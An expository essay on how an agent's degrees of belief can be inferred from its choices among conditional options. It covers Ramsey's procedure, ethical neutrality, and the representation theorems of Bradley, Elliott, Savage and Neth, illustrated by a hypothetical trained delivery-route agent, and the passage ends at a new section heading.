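# Inferring an AI agent's credences from its conditional choices

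## What it means to read a belief from a choice

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). People seldom know their own credences precisely, and they may report them carelessly or dishonestly, so philosophers and economists have long inferred credences from choices instead. Someone who pays 70 pence for a ticket that returns a pound if it rains, and nothing otherwise, seems to be at least 70 percent confident that it will rain. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey developed this idea into a procedure for deriving both a person's degrees of belief and the strength of their desires from their preferences among such bets.

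Ramsey was writing about people, but developers now train artificial agents that act on the world. Some of these agents cannot say what they take to be true, and others can say it but may not act on it. Whether an observer can infer a trained agent's beliefs from its choices depends partly on how it was trained and partly on what "believes" means.

### The delivery agent

Imagine an agent that plans the route of a delivery van. Each morning it receives a map, a list of orders and the latest traffic reports, and outputs a route. Its developer trained it on many thousands of simulated delivery days. After each one, a training algorithm adjusted the numbers in the agent's neural network to make routes that delivered more parcels more likely. The resulting rule, which maps the agent's inputs to its actions, is its policy. The situations it met in training, and how often it met each, make up its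 training distribution. Suppose that a particular bridge was closed on one simulated day in twenty, and that the agent never encountered a wager in training.

This morning the van can cross the river by the bridge or go round by the ring road. Let p be the proposition that the bridge is closed. The outcomes look like this:

| | Bridge closed (p) | Bridge open (not p) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 2 parcels delivered | 10 parcels delivered |
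| Take the ring road | 7 parcels delivered | 7 parcels delivered |

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent's utilities cover everything that motivates it, "from bodily cravings to moral principles", so they need not involve money or welfare. We assume for now that the delivery agent values only delivered parcels, and values each one equally, so the number of parcels delivered can serve as its utility. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them would not change which route ranks highest.

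The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with the agent's credences as weights. Write Cr(p) for the agent's credence that the bridge is closed. Then

EU(bridge) = Cr(p) × 2 + (1 − Cr(p)) × 10 = 10 − 8 × Cr(p)

and EU(ring road) = 7, whatever the credence. With a credence of 0.2 the bridge has an expected utility of 8.4 and beats the ring road. With a credence of 0.5 it has 6 and loses. (The name misleads a little, since no van ever delivers 8.4 parcels.) The standard theory holds that a rational agent picks the option with the greatest expected utility, so this agent should switch routes at a credence of 3/8.

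A conditional option has the form "A if p, B if not p", so its outcome depends on whether the proposition p is true. Taking the bridge is already such an option, since it yields two parcels if the bridge is closed and ten if it is open, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that every act in every decision problem has this form. A tester can also build conditional options that wouldn't arise on an ordinary morning. For example, she might offer the agent a choice between adding two parcels to the day's deliveries for certain and adding five if the bridge turns out to be closed but none if it is open.

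The figure 0.2 may not be stored anywhere in the agent's network, just as it may not be stored in a person's head. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence to mass. A lump of iron contains no numbers, but heavier things behave differently from lighter ones, and a balance turns that difference into a scale. The book also considers the view that credence is a felt intensity of conviction, but finds it unconvincing because it is hard to see why such a feeling should guide choices in proportion to its strength or respond to evidence. If credences have regular effects anywhere, what an agent is prepared to risk is a natural place to look for them.

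### Preferences and recorded choices

Here, the agent prefers the ring road to the bridge if it would take the ring road when both were available. This preference is a disposition, like the brittleness of a glass that never breaks. The depot's log of last month's routes records only the choices the agent happened to face, under the traffic reports of those days. It contains no choice between getting five parcels if the bridge is closed and getting two for certain, because nobody made that offer. If preferences were only recorded choices, the agent would have no preference between most pairs of options. Ramsey's method needs many preferences that no recorded choice shows.

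Even if we know how an agent would respond to a bet, we can misjudge what it believes now, because the offer itself carries information. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is almost certain that he will buy no bets today. He should still refuse to pay nearly a pound for a bet that returns a pound if he buys no bets today, since buying it would make him lose it. A more ordinary example is a dispatcher who suddenly offers a bonus that depends on the bridge, which gives the agent some reason to think that something unusual is happening with the bridge. According to *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, whether an agent would accept a bet depends on its credence once it faces the bet, which may differ from its credence beforehand.

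Some writers therefore use "preference" to mean an attitude instead, that of ranking one state of affairs above another from one's current point of view. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, treats preference as this kind of attitude, but one so closely tied to choice that in most cases each can be inferred from the other. From here on, "preference" means the disposition unless a writer clearly means the attitude.

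### Why one choice is never enough

If the van takes the ring road and the agent cares only about parcels, the agent's credence that the bridge is closed is at least 3/8. Both 0.4 and 0.99 meet that bound. To get a single number, a tester would have to vary the terms, such as how many parcels the ring road delivers, until she found the indifference point at which the agent switches routes.

The larger difficulty lies in the "if". A table of outcomes has to include everything that matters to the agent, and perhaps this one leaves something out. Suppose that training has left the agent with an aversion to bridges, so that setting out for one costs it as much as losing d parcels. Now

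EU(bridge) = 10 − 8 × Cr(p) − d

and the agent takes the ring road whenever 8 × Cr(p) + d is greater than 3. An agent with no aversion and a credence of 0.5 meets that condition. So does one with an aversion worth four parcels and a credence of 0.05, which is to say an agent nearly sure that the bridge is open. Both vans turn onto the ring road at the same junction.

The rain ticket from the opening has the same weakness. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a traveller in the rain who has £1.50 and needs £1.70 for the bus. A stranger offers to take the £1.50, toss a coin, and give her £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. It makes sense for her to accept, because £1.50 won't get her on the bus and the alternative is a fifty-minute walk. She may well think the coin is fair, but anyone who inferred her credence from the price would conclude that she is at least 88 percent confident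 of heads (1.50 divided by 1.70).

The same belief can also lead to different behaviours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A belief leads to an action only when combined with a desire and other beliefs, such as that umbrellas keep water off. So a single choice constrains credence and utility jointly, never credence alone. Whether a large, well-chosen pattern of choices can do better is contested.

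### Behaviourism, functionalism and measurement

Three different claims can stand behind the statement that a choice reveals a belief, and they are easy to run together.

Behaviourism, in the sense relevant here, is the claim that believing something is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this doctrine from a looser attitude with the same name, which demands behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind. Hardly anyone objects to the attitude, but most philosophers no longer infer from "behaviour is our ground for ascribing beliefs" that "beliefs consist in behaviour", though the entry grants that the inference has some appeal. One reason is that the behaviourist's translation of "believes" has to use another mental word, "wants". Arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock amounts to believing in a two o'clock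 appointment only if the patient wants to be on time. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers the most telling objection to be that behaviourism conflicts with our ordinary practice of citing beliefs as causes. If the belief that the bridge is closed is just the tendency to avoid the bridge, the belief cannot cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

Functionalism ties mental states to behaviour without identifying the two. It defines a mental state as whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The delivery agent's belief that the bridge is closed would be the state that closure reports tend to produce and that tends to produce detours when the agent also aims to deliver parcels. Because the role includes the agent's aim, Gene is not a counterexample. Functionalists define all the states at once, through their relations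 to each other and to inputs and behaviour, which avoids the apparent circle of defining belief by desire and desire by belief. The view also allows that silicon could play the role as well as neurons, so it leaves open the possibility that a trained network has beliefs in the full sense.

The more modest claim, about measurement, is that choices are evidence of credence, as the height of a mercury column is evidence of temperature. It leaves open what credence is, so functionalists can accept it, and so can representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and ready for use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) frames the question that divides them as whether being disposed to act as though something is the case is tantamount to believing it or "merely an outward sign of belief". Elliott distinguishes two senses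 of "measurement": assigning numbers to a quantity, as when we settle what 20 degrees stands for, and finding a value in practice, as with a thermometer. His defence of the link between credence and preference concerns the first sense. He expressly sets aside whether observers could determine anyone's credences by watching them choose, which is the pressing question for someone with an agent to test.

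The three claims differ on an artificial case. Suppose a second agent is just a giant table that lists the route copied from the first agent for every possible input. The two agents would make the same choice in every situation, so a behaviourist has to say that they have the same beliefs. A functionalist can disagree, because nothing in the table corresponds to a state that closure reports cause and that then combines with an aim to produce a choice. Someone who treats choices as evidence will say that both agents give the same reading, but will want to examine how each agent works before deciding what explains it. This reading is called a revealed credence, which is the number that a stated procedure derives from an agent's choices, whether or not the agent believes to that degree.

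### What changes when the agent is trained

Experimenters already know a good deal about human subjects. They can assume, for example, that people would rather have ten pounds than five. Animal psychologists create a similarly predictable desire before a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of behaviourism, they typically keep laboratory rats below their normal body weight so that they can assume the rats want the food.

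That assumption is harder to justify for the delivery agent. Nobody wrote beliefs or aims into it. The developer chose a score, the number of parcels delivered, and the training algorithm kept whatever internal numbers raised that score. A policy that aims to deliver parcels would do well under such training, but so might one that aims to keep the van moving, if moving vans delivered more parcels in the simulator. We stipulated earlier that the agent values parcels, but for a real agent this would be a hypothesis. Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, warns that one can rationalize any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He concludes that talk of a model's beliefs needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe in its position. People also fall short of such standards, as he admits, but we know much more about how they do.

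A related problem is how to reward the agent. A tester can pay a person, but the agent has no use for money and may want nothing the tester can give. Even if it wants parcels delivered, a message promising five extra deliveries is unlike anything in its training distribution, so the route it then chooses may show only how its policy handles strange text.

The tester of a trained agent does have one advantage over a psychologist, though. A person answering a tenth question about the bridge may be influenced by the previous nine. The tester can avoid this by making a thousand copies of the agent from the same saved state and giving each a different offer, so that no copy remembers what the others saw. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, she can also give many copies the same offer and count how many make each choice. A near-even split would be some evidence of indifference, which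 a single choice cannot distinguish from a slight preference. Copying does not remove the effect of the offer itself, since each copy still reads the one it gets.

It also becomes less clear whose belief is being tested. For language models, Wilder asks whether the believer is the base model, the model with a particular set of standing instructions, or the model with a whole conversation. Different instructions can produce behaviour that no single set of beliefs and aims would explain, in which case the model may be better described as a platform that can run several agents. The delivery agent raises a milder version of the problem. Its policy stays the same from day to day while the traffic reports change, so a credence about the bridge belongs to the policy together with that morning's inputs.

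There are four main positions on what choices can show about belief. The first is that if an agent's preferences among options of the form "A if p, B if not p" are orderly enough, only one set of credences fits them. The second is that belief is more than a role in choice, since beliefs also respond to evidence and are used in reasoning, whatever the agent goes on to do. The third is that choices cannot separate credence from utility, because an agent may value the same parcel more when the bridge is closed than when it is open. The fourth is that an agent that succeeds across a wide enough range of tasks must have some model of how its actions change the world, and that we can infer this model from its behaviour.

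## The case that conditional choices fix credences

The van's route depends on both the agent's credence and its utilities. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey proposed starting with options for which the credence cancels out. A tester can measure the agent's utilities from its choices among those options, then use those utilities and its choices among other options to measure its credences.

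Ramsey only sketched this procedure, and later philosophers filled in the details. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004), Ramsey turned to choices because he doubted that people can measure their confidence by introspection. Our firmest beliefs often come with no feeling at all, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Ramsey also assumed that people choose roughly as expected utility theory describes. He admitted that the theory could not fit all the facts, but compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful though we know it is false. On the reading in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017), the theory only has to hold for considered choices between simple options.

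### Ramsey's procedure

The tester first needs to know how the agent ranks outcomes and conditional options. Ramsey imagined a tester who had convinced her subject that the tester had "the power of the Almighty" and could bring about any course of events. Suppose the delivery agent's tester can add parcels to the day's deliveries on any condition she likes, and the agent takes her offers at face value.

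She then looks for a proposition in which the agent has a credence of exactly one half. Let h be the proposition that a coin tossed at the depot lands heads. She picks two outcomes, B (ten extra parcels) and C (none), and checks that the agent prefers B to C. Then she offers a choice between "B if h, C if not" and "C if h, B if not". If the agent is indifferent,

Cr(h) × u(B) + (1 − Cr(h)) × u(C) = Cr(h) × u(C) + (1 − Cr(h)) × u(B)

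which rearranges to (2 × Cr(h) − 1) × (u(B) − u(C)) = 0. Since the agent prefers B to C, the second bracket isn't zero, so Cr(h) must be 1/2. The tester has found a credence without knowing either utility.

The reasoning breaks down if the agent values parcels more when the coin lands heads, because then u(B) on the left of the equation is a different number from u(B) on the right. Ramsey therefore required h to be ethically neutral, which means that its truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent values any outcome. (The term has nothing to do with ethics in the usual sense.)

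The coin can now serve as a balance for comparing differences in value. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if h, D if not" and "B if h, C if not", for some outcomes A, B, C and D. Each outcome carries a weight of one half, so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and therefore

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

*Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2023) explains that indifference between two such options shows that the two differences in utility are equal. A plain ranking cannot show this, because it gives the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are.

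To build a scale, the tester sets the utility of zero parcels at 0 and of eight parcels at 1. She finds the guaranteed number of parcels that the agent would accept as an equal exchange for "8 if h, 0 if not", and gives that number a utility of 1/2. The outcome halfway between that number and nothing gets 1/4, and she can keep halving to make the scale finer. To extend the scale upwards, she looks for an outcome for which eight parcels is the halfway point between it and nothing, and gives it a utility of 2. If the halfway points are four parcels and two parcels, and the higher outcome is sixteen, then the agent seems to value each parcel equally, and she can go back to using the number of parcels as its utility.

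Only now does she ask about the bridge. Let p again be the proposition that it is closed. She looks for an outcome A that the agent, if it got A for certain, would find exactly as good as "B if p, C if not". Then

u(A) = Cr(p) × u(B) + (1 − Cr(p)) × u(C)

and solving for the credence gives Ramsey's definition:

Cr(p) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

Suppose an agent is indifferent between three extra parcels for certain and a gamble that yields 10 extra parcels if the bridge is closed and 0 if it is open. If each extra parcel is worth the same to the agent, its credence that the bridge is closed is (3 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.3. The zero and unit chosen for the utility scale do not affect this figure, because both cancel out of the ratio.

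The inferred credence still depends on the agent's utility scale. Suppose a second agent values each further parcel less than the last, and its utility is the square root of the number of parcels. If it also finds three parcels for certain as good as the bridge option, its credence is √3 / √10, or about 0.55. A choice between three parcels for certain and "10 if heads, 0 if tails" distinguishes the two agents. The first takes the coin option, which is worth five parcels to it, while the second takes the three parcels. Coin options would similarly have shown that the traveller who needed £1.70 for the bus valued £1.50 hardly more than nothing.

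An aversion to driving over bridges made the van's choice of route hard to interpret, but it need not affect these choices, because neither option requires the van to go near the bridge.

### Conditional credence

Ramsey gave a parallel definition for conditional credence, the degree to which an agent believes one proposition on the supposition that another is true. Let q be the proposition that the river is in flood. The tester compares two options that differ only in what happens if q is true:

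| | Flood, bridge closed | Flood, bridge open | No flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | A | A | D |
| Second option | B | C | D |

If the agent is indifferent between them, the D terms cancel, and dividing what remains by Cr(q) gives

Cr(p given q) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

This is the earlier formula applied only to the days when the river floods. For example, the agent might be indifferent between two options that both yield 4 parcels if there is no flood. If there is a flood, the first yields 6 parcels, while the second yields 10 if the bridge is closed and 0 if it is open. If the agent's value is linear in parcels, its credence that the bridge is closed given a flood is 0.6, twice its unconditional credence of 0.3.

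According to *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the definition presupposes that a credence in p given q equals the credence in "p and q" divided by the credence in q. A tester can check whether an agent's choices fit this rule. If the agent's choices between simple options show a credence of 0.4 in a flood, the agent should be indifferent between "10 parcels if there is a flood and the bridge is closed, 0 otherwise" and 2.4 parcels, or the closest equivalent the tester can offer. Ramsey used conditional credences to argue that degrees of belief measured in his way obey the laws of probability.

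### From a procedure to a theorem

The procedure works only if the agent's preferences are orderly. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utilities will fit. Ramsey listed eight axioms and claimed that a utility scale can represent preferences that satisfy them. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. They show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities.

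Bradley reconstructs the proof that Ramsey left out. Some of its conditions require the agent to be consistent. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings never run in a circle, and it makes no difference which neutral half-credence proposition the tester uses. Other conditions require a rich supply of outcomes. For instance, there must be an outcome halfway in value between any two, and no outcome can be infinitely better than another. Together, these conditions make differences in value behave like differences in length, so that if the gap between A and B is at least as large as the gap between C and D, which is at least as large as the gap between E and F, then the first gap is at least as large as the last. Bradley traces the strategy to the German mathematician Hölder, who showed in his theory of measurement when an ordering of this sort can be represented by numbers.

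The theorem leaves the tester free to choose only the zero and the unit of the utility scale. Ramsey's definition then gives one credence for each proposition, provided the answer does not depend on which prizes she used. Conditional choices are supposed to fix credences in the sense that the agent's preferences determine them uniquely.

Bradley also separates the question of whether a rational agent must maximize expected utility from the question of how to measure the credences of an agent that does. Ramsey offered little argument that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, but Bradley thinks Ramsey's solution to the measurement problem remains in many ways unsurpassed. Ramsey's 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize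 expected utility.

### Doing without ethical neutrality

The whole procedure depends on finding a proposition like h, but such a proposition is surprisingly hard to define. Ramsey's definition relied on logical atomism, which few philosophers now accept. According to this doctrine, the world is made up of elementary facts that can vary independently. If that were true, we could compare two worlds that differed only in how the coin landed and ask whether the agent valued them equally.

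Bradley's version avoids it by defining a proposition P as ethically neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent is indifferent between Q, "Q and P", and "Q and not P". Elliott objects that a definition of this form excludes coin tosses too. Let Q be the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins. Then "Q and heads" means I get the money, "Q and tails" means I get the kick, and hardly anyone is indifferent between those. We can construct a similar Q for any proposition whose truth is an open question, so nothing comes close to being neutral in this sense.

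One response is to consider only the detailed outcomes that appear in the options, which would rule out contrived propositions like Q. Elliott replies that we would still need a reason to think that most agents have a neutral proposition with a credence of one half, and Ramsey gives none. The lack of a reason would be especially awkward for anyone who defines credence by the procedure, since an agent without such a proposition would then have no degrees of belief.

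Elliott's solution is to stop using the same two outcomes on both sides of the comparison, and to use outcomes that are equally good instead. Suppose the delivery agent dislikes closures, so that it values ten parcels on a day when the bridge is closed exactly as much as eight on a day when it is open. Call that value x. It also values four parcels with the bridge closed as much as two with the bridge open, and we can call that value y. Now compare two options:

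| | Bridge closed | Bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 parcels (x) | 2 parcels (y) |
| Second option | 4 parcels (y) | 8 parcels (x) |

If the agent is indifferent between them, then Cr(p) × x + (1 − Cr(p)) × y equals Cr(p) × y + (1 − Cr(p)) × x. Since x and y differ, Cr(p) must be 1/2. So the bridge can serve as the coin even though the agent cares a great deal whether it is closed.

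The same method works for the rest of Ramsey's procedure. Instead of a neutral proposition, Elliott requires that for any two outcomes there is some proposition with credence one half that would be true in an outcome as good as the first and false in an outcome as good as the second. He finds this plausible in most cases. For example, if a coin far away landed heads and nobody noticed, a world that differed only in the coin landing tails would usually be just as good. Given eight further axioms, and the condition that the measured credence does not depend on which prizes the tester uses, he proves that there is exactly one credence function, along with a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

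Unlike Ramsey's, the credences that Elliott's theorem assigns to an agent need not obey the laws of probability. The agent could be more confident that the bridge is closed and the river is in flood than that the bridge is closed. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent handles options with three or more outcomes sensibly. Elliott considers this looseness an advantage, because ordinary people's credences probably aren't coherent, and a method that could find only coherent ones would misdescribe them. Adding conditions gives the credences more structure. For example, if the agent doesn't care about the order in which the two halves of an option appear, its credences in p and in "not p" will add up to 1.

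This method requires the agent to rank whole situations, including some that differ in whether the bridge is closed. Ramsey's Almighty could offer a van the choice between ten parcels with a closed bridge and eight with an open one. A tester who cannot open or close bridges cannot make that offer, and the argument that choices cannot separate credence from utility relies on this limitation. Elliott raises a different practical difficulty. A complete measurement would require infinitely many preferences, and the longer it took, the more likely a person's beliefs and desires would be to change. The tester of a trained agent can avoid these changes by starting each question from a fresh copy.

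### Conditional prospects and Savage's acts

Bradley calls options like "10 parcels if the bridge is closed, 0 if it is open" conditional prospects. He considers the word "gambles" misleading, and notes that Ramsey never used it. Conditional prospects are possibilities that we express with conditional sentences, such as "if it is hot today it will rain tomorrow, and if not it will snow". Someone can prefer one such possibility to another without being offered a bet, just as a picnicker can hope that if it rains, it will rain early. So the tester might ask her subject to choose as though the options were available, without persuading him that she controls the weather. Elliott thinks this would reduce the risk of changing the subject's credences before measuring them. If an agent can only output routes, however, observers can still learn its ranking of possibilities only from its choices.

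Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, makes conditional prospects the basis of a general theory. The agent has preferences over plain possibilities, such as that the bridge is closed, and over conditional ones built from them. Bradley proves that if these preferences satisfy certain conditions of rationality and some technical conditions, then a pair of functions represents them. One measures degrees of belief, and the preferences determine it uniquely. The other measures degrees of desire, and is unique apart from the choice of scale. For a conditional prospect with two branches, the functions are related as follows:

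u(B if p, C if not) = Cr(p) × u(B and p) + (1 − Cr(p)) × u(C and not p)

The utilities on the right are assigned to combinations, such as ten parcels delivered while the bridge is closed. The value of ten parcels can therefore depend on whether the bridge is closed.

Bradley's conditions also imply that the agent's credence in "if the river floods, the bridge will close" equals its conditional credence that the bridge will close given a flood. Philosophers call this Adams' Thesis, and many consider it refuted, because David Lewis and others showed that it leads to absurd results if conditionals behave logically like any other proposition. Bradley thinks the way people reason with conditionals supports the thesis, so he keeps it and gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions.

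The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known alternative to Ramsey's framework in 1954. Savage describes a decision using a set of states, which cover everything the agent is uncertain about, and a set of outcomes, which cover everything it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Taking an umbrella yields "stay dry" if it rains and "carry an unnecessary umbrella" if it doesn't. An act closely resembles a conditional prospect, and Bradley treats Savage's acts as a special case of one, but Savage adds two strong assumptions.

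First, Savage's framework counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act, and the agent must have preferences about all of these acts. If one outcome is "the van crosses the open bridge with ten parcels", the framework includes an act that produces this outcome when the bridge is closed. It also includes constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, even in states that rule that outcome out. It is hard to know what it would mean to prefer such an act. Elliott excludes these impossible options by requiring each outcome to settle whether the condition is true.

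Savage's other assumption is that an outcome is equally valuable in every state. In Elliott's example, a swim in the sea would have to be worth the same whether the water was warm or sharks had just attacked someone nearby. We could make "swimming near sharks" a separate outcome, but then some acts would again pair outcomes with states in which they can't occur. Ramsey introduced ethical neutrality because he saw that the value of an outcome can depend on the condition attached to it.

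### Agents whose preferences are partly irrational

All these theorems assume that the agent's preferences are orderly over a wide range of options, and people's preferences often aren't. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. No utilities make both preferences consistent with expected utility theory. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the second preference means that 0.1 × u(5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u(1 million). Adding 0.89 × u(1 million) to both sides shows that the lottery in the first choice has a higher expected utility than the certain million,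 which contradicts the first preference.

People also make plainer mistakes. In an experiment that Neth cites, most subjects preferred a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $12, a 5 percent chance of $90 and an 85 percent chance of $96 to one with a 5 percent chance of $12, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 90 percent chance of $96. Yet the lottery they turned down gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Presumably these people still had opinions about what was likely. Neth adds that if we could ascribe credences only to agents that already maximized expected utility, the advice to maximize expected utility would be useless, because it would apply only to those already following it.

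Neth's method starts from comparisons between propositions. Take any two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, say five parcels and none. If the agent prefers "5 parcels if X, 0 if not" to "5 parcels if Y, 0 if not", it presumably thinks that X is more likely than Y, since it would rather have the better prize ride on the more likely proposition. If it is indifferent, it thinks that they are equally likely. And if X and Y are the only two possibilities and the agent is indifferent between betting on them, its credence in each is one half. This borrows Savage's definition of comparative probability, but Neth assumes much less about the agent's other preferences. The conditions are:

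- The agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
- Which of two propositions it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes. If it would rather bet on a closure than on a flood for one parcel, the same is true for ten.
- For any given pair of prizes, it can rank all bets that offer those prizes, and the ranking is transitive.
- It never prefers a bet to getting the better prize for certain, or getting the worse prize for certain to a bet.
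- Adding the same extra way of winning to two bets doesn't change which it prefers. If it prefers betting on X to betting on Y, and Z is incompatible with both, then it prefers betting on "X or Z" to betting on "Y or Z", and the reverse also holds.
- It can divide up possibilities very finely. If it prefers betting on X to betting on Y, then there is some way of splitting all the possibilities into a finite number of cases such that it would still prefer the bet on X if any one of those cases were added to Y.

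Neth proves that, given these conditions, exactly one set of probabilities matches the agent's comparisons, and the proof shows how to find it. Suppose the agent considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely. With two tosses there are four sequences, and the agent would rather bet on a closure than on one of them, but would rather bet on two of them than on a closure. Its credence in a closure is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5. With four tosses there are sixteen sequences, and the agent's preference switches between four and five of them, so its credence is between 0.25 and 0.3125. With six tosses the preference switches between nineteen and twenty of sixty-four sequences, so the credence is between about 0.297 and 0.3125. More tosses narrow the range around 0.3 as much as we like.

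The conditions apply only to bets with two outcomes, so an agent can meet them and still have the Allais preferences, make the mistake with the $96 lottery, and have no view about whether being a doctor is better than being a rock star. This matters if an agent values each parcel equally but will give up some expected parcels for certainty. Such an agent might accept two parcels for certain in place of "10 if closed, 0 if open" even though its credence in a closure is 0.3, and Ramsey's formula would then give 0.2. Neth's method compares one risky option with another, so a general taste for certainty should affect both options equally.

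The method also assumes less about the agent's utilities. Suppose the developer had scored each simulated day as a success if the van delivered at least five parcels and as a failure otherwise, and the agent came to care only about that score. Ramsey's scale could not be built, because no outcome would lie halfway in value between success and failure. Neth's method needs only two outcomes of unequal value, so success and failure are enough. But its last condition requires a very fine division of possibilities, which no finite set of states can provide.

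Neth suggests that the tester needs this condition to reach an exact number, but that an agent can have beliefs without it. On the view Neth favours, comparative confidence is a real feature of the agent's mind, and the numbers are a convenient way of describing it. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes might therefore have opinions about what is likely that no bet could reveal. However, the method inherits Savage's assumption that the prize is worth the same whichever proposition wins it. If parcels matter more to the agent when the bridge is closed, it may prefer to bet on a closure even if it doesn't think a closure is more likely.

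### Which conditions a trained agent might fail

Some of these conditions seem obvious for a person but may fail for a neural network. Elliott calls it extremely plausible that the order in which an option lists its outcomes doesn't affect its value. But "10 if closed, 0 if open" and "0 if open, 10 if closed" are different inputs to a neural network, and training may not have taught it to treat them alike. Suppose it matches the first with three parcels and the second with four. The first gives a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed. Elliott's definition, applied to the second, gives a credence of (4 − 10) / (0 − 10), or 0.6, that the bridge is open. The two credences add up to 0.9. The tester could average over both orders, but she would then be choosing a number that the agent's preferences do not determine.

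The agent might also respond differently to different prizes. If the van never carried more than ten parcels in training, the agent might choose erratically when offered fifty, and the tester might then calculate a different credence from large prizes than from small ones. Ramsey, Elliott and Neth all rule this out by assumption. The tester can check for it by repeating the measurement with several pairs of prizes and seeing whether the credences agree.

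A route planner may have no input that reports the results of coin tosses, so the tester has to find a substitute that the planner can represent. One candidate is whether the first address on the list has an even house number, but the agent may care about that, because even numbers are usually on one side of the street and the side can affect a route. Elliott's method still works if the tester can find situations with even and odd numbers that the agent values equally. Neth's method needs many equally likely cases, and an agent that met only a few kinds of random event in training may not treat the possible results of a long series of coin tosses as equally likely.

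An agent may also violate, for another reason, the requirement that adding the same extra way of winning to both bets leaves its preference unchanged. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but when yellow is added to both bets, they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", apparently because they prefer to know the odds. No set of probabilities fits both choices. A developer who penalized a van heavily for going wrong in unfamiliar conditions could unintentionally produce a similar pattern, and Neth's method does not cover agents that choose this way.

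Other failures would only leave the tester with a range instead of a single credence. Parcels come in whole numbers, so she may find that the agent chooses three parcels over the bridge option but the bridge option over two parcels. If value is linear, the agent's credence is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neth's method also gives a range if the agent cannot tell nineteen chances in sixty-four from twenty.

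The condition that the agent can rank every pair of bets is hard to check. A person who cannot compare two options may hesitate or say so, but a policy returns an output for every input, whether or not it ranks the options. Circular choices would show that the agent has no consistent ranking. Finding none among a hundred bets is evidence only about those bets, while the theorems require a consistent ranking of every bet the agent could face.

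## The case that belief is more than a role in choice

Suppose the tester could check every bet and found the delivery agent's preferences perfectly orderly. A representation theorem would then assign the agent a single credence, say 0.3, that the bridge is closed. The theorem proves only that the agent chooses as if it had that credence. To conclude that the agent does have it, the tester must also assume that if an agent's preferences fit only one set of utilities and coherent credences, those are its actual utilities and credences. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls this assumption Representation Accuracy and rejects it. He thinks that beliefs are our way of representing the world, and that guiding choices is only one of the things they do.

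### An agent with no preferences

The best-known example of belief without preference comes from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), and Elliott discusses it at length. A Zen Buddhist monk looks across a valley and believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side and that K2 does not. Offering him bets on this would be pointless, because "he is indifferent among all things". Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is conceivable, any account that links credence to preference by definition is wrong.

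Ramsey's method cannot measure the monk's credences. Ten parcels and no parcels have the same utility for him, which we can call k, so whatever his credence in p,

EU(10 parcels if p, 0 if not) = Cr(p) × k + (1 − Cr(p)) × k = k

A second monk with quite different opinions about the valley would be indifferent among the same options. An artificial agent could be in a similar state. Suppose the developer trained a network to predict traffic before training it to choose routes. After the first stage, the network might already represent the bridge as closed but have no preference about which way the van should go.

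Some people reply that nobody could be indifferent to everything, since even the monk would surely rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. Elliott thinks this reply doesn't help, because under the usual decision theories some less extreme patterns of preference also fit several sets of credences. Theorems exclude those patterns only by adding conditions that few people find plausible, such as Savage's requirement that the agent rank every possible act.

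The monk refutes the view that an agent's credences are nothing more than its current preferences. Elliott accepts this but doubts that many people ever held that view. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", which implies that the belief is separate from the preferences it helps to produce. His theorem and Savage's both apply only to agents that prefer some things to others, so the monk shows at most that the theorems leave out some believers. The monk is a bigger problem for the philosopher Patrick Maher, who regards credences and utilities as essentially a device for interpreting preferences, because the monk's preferences fit every set of credences equally well. Elliott suggests that Maher could either deny that there is any fact about what the monk believes or accept that something other than preferences determines it.

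### The other effects of belief

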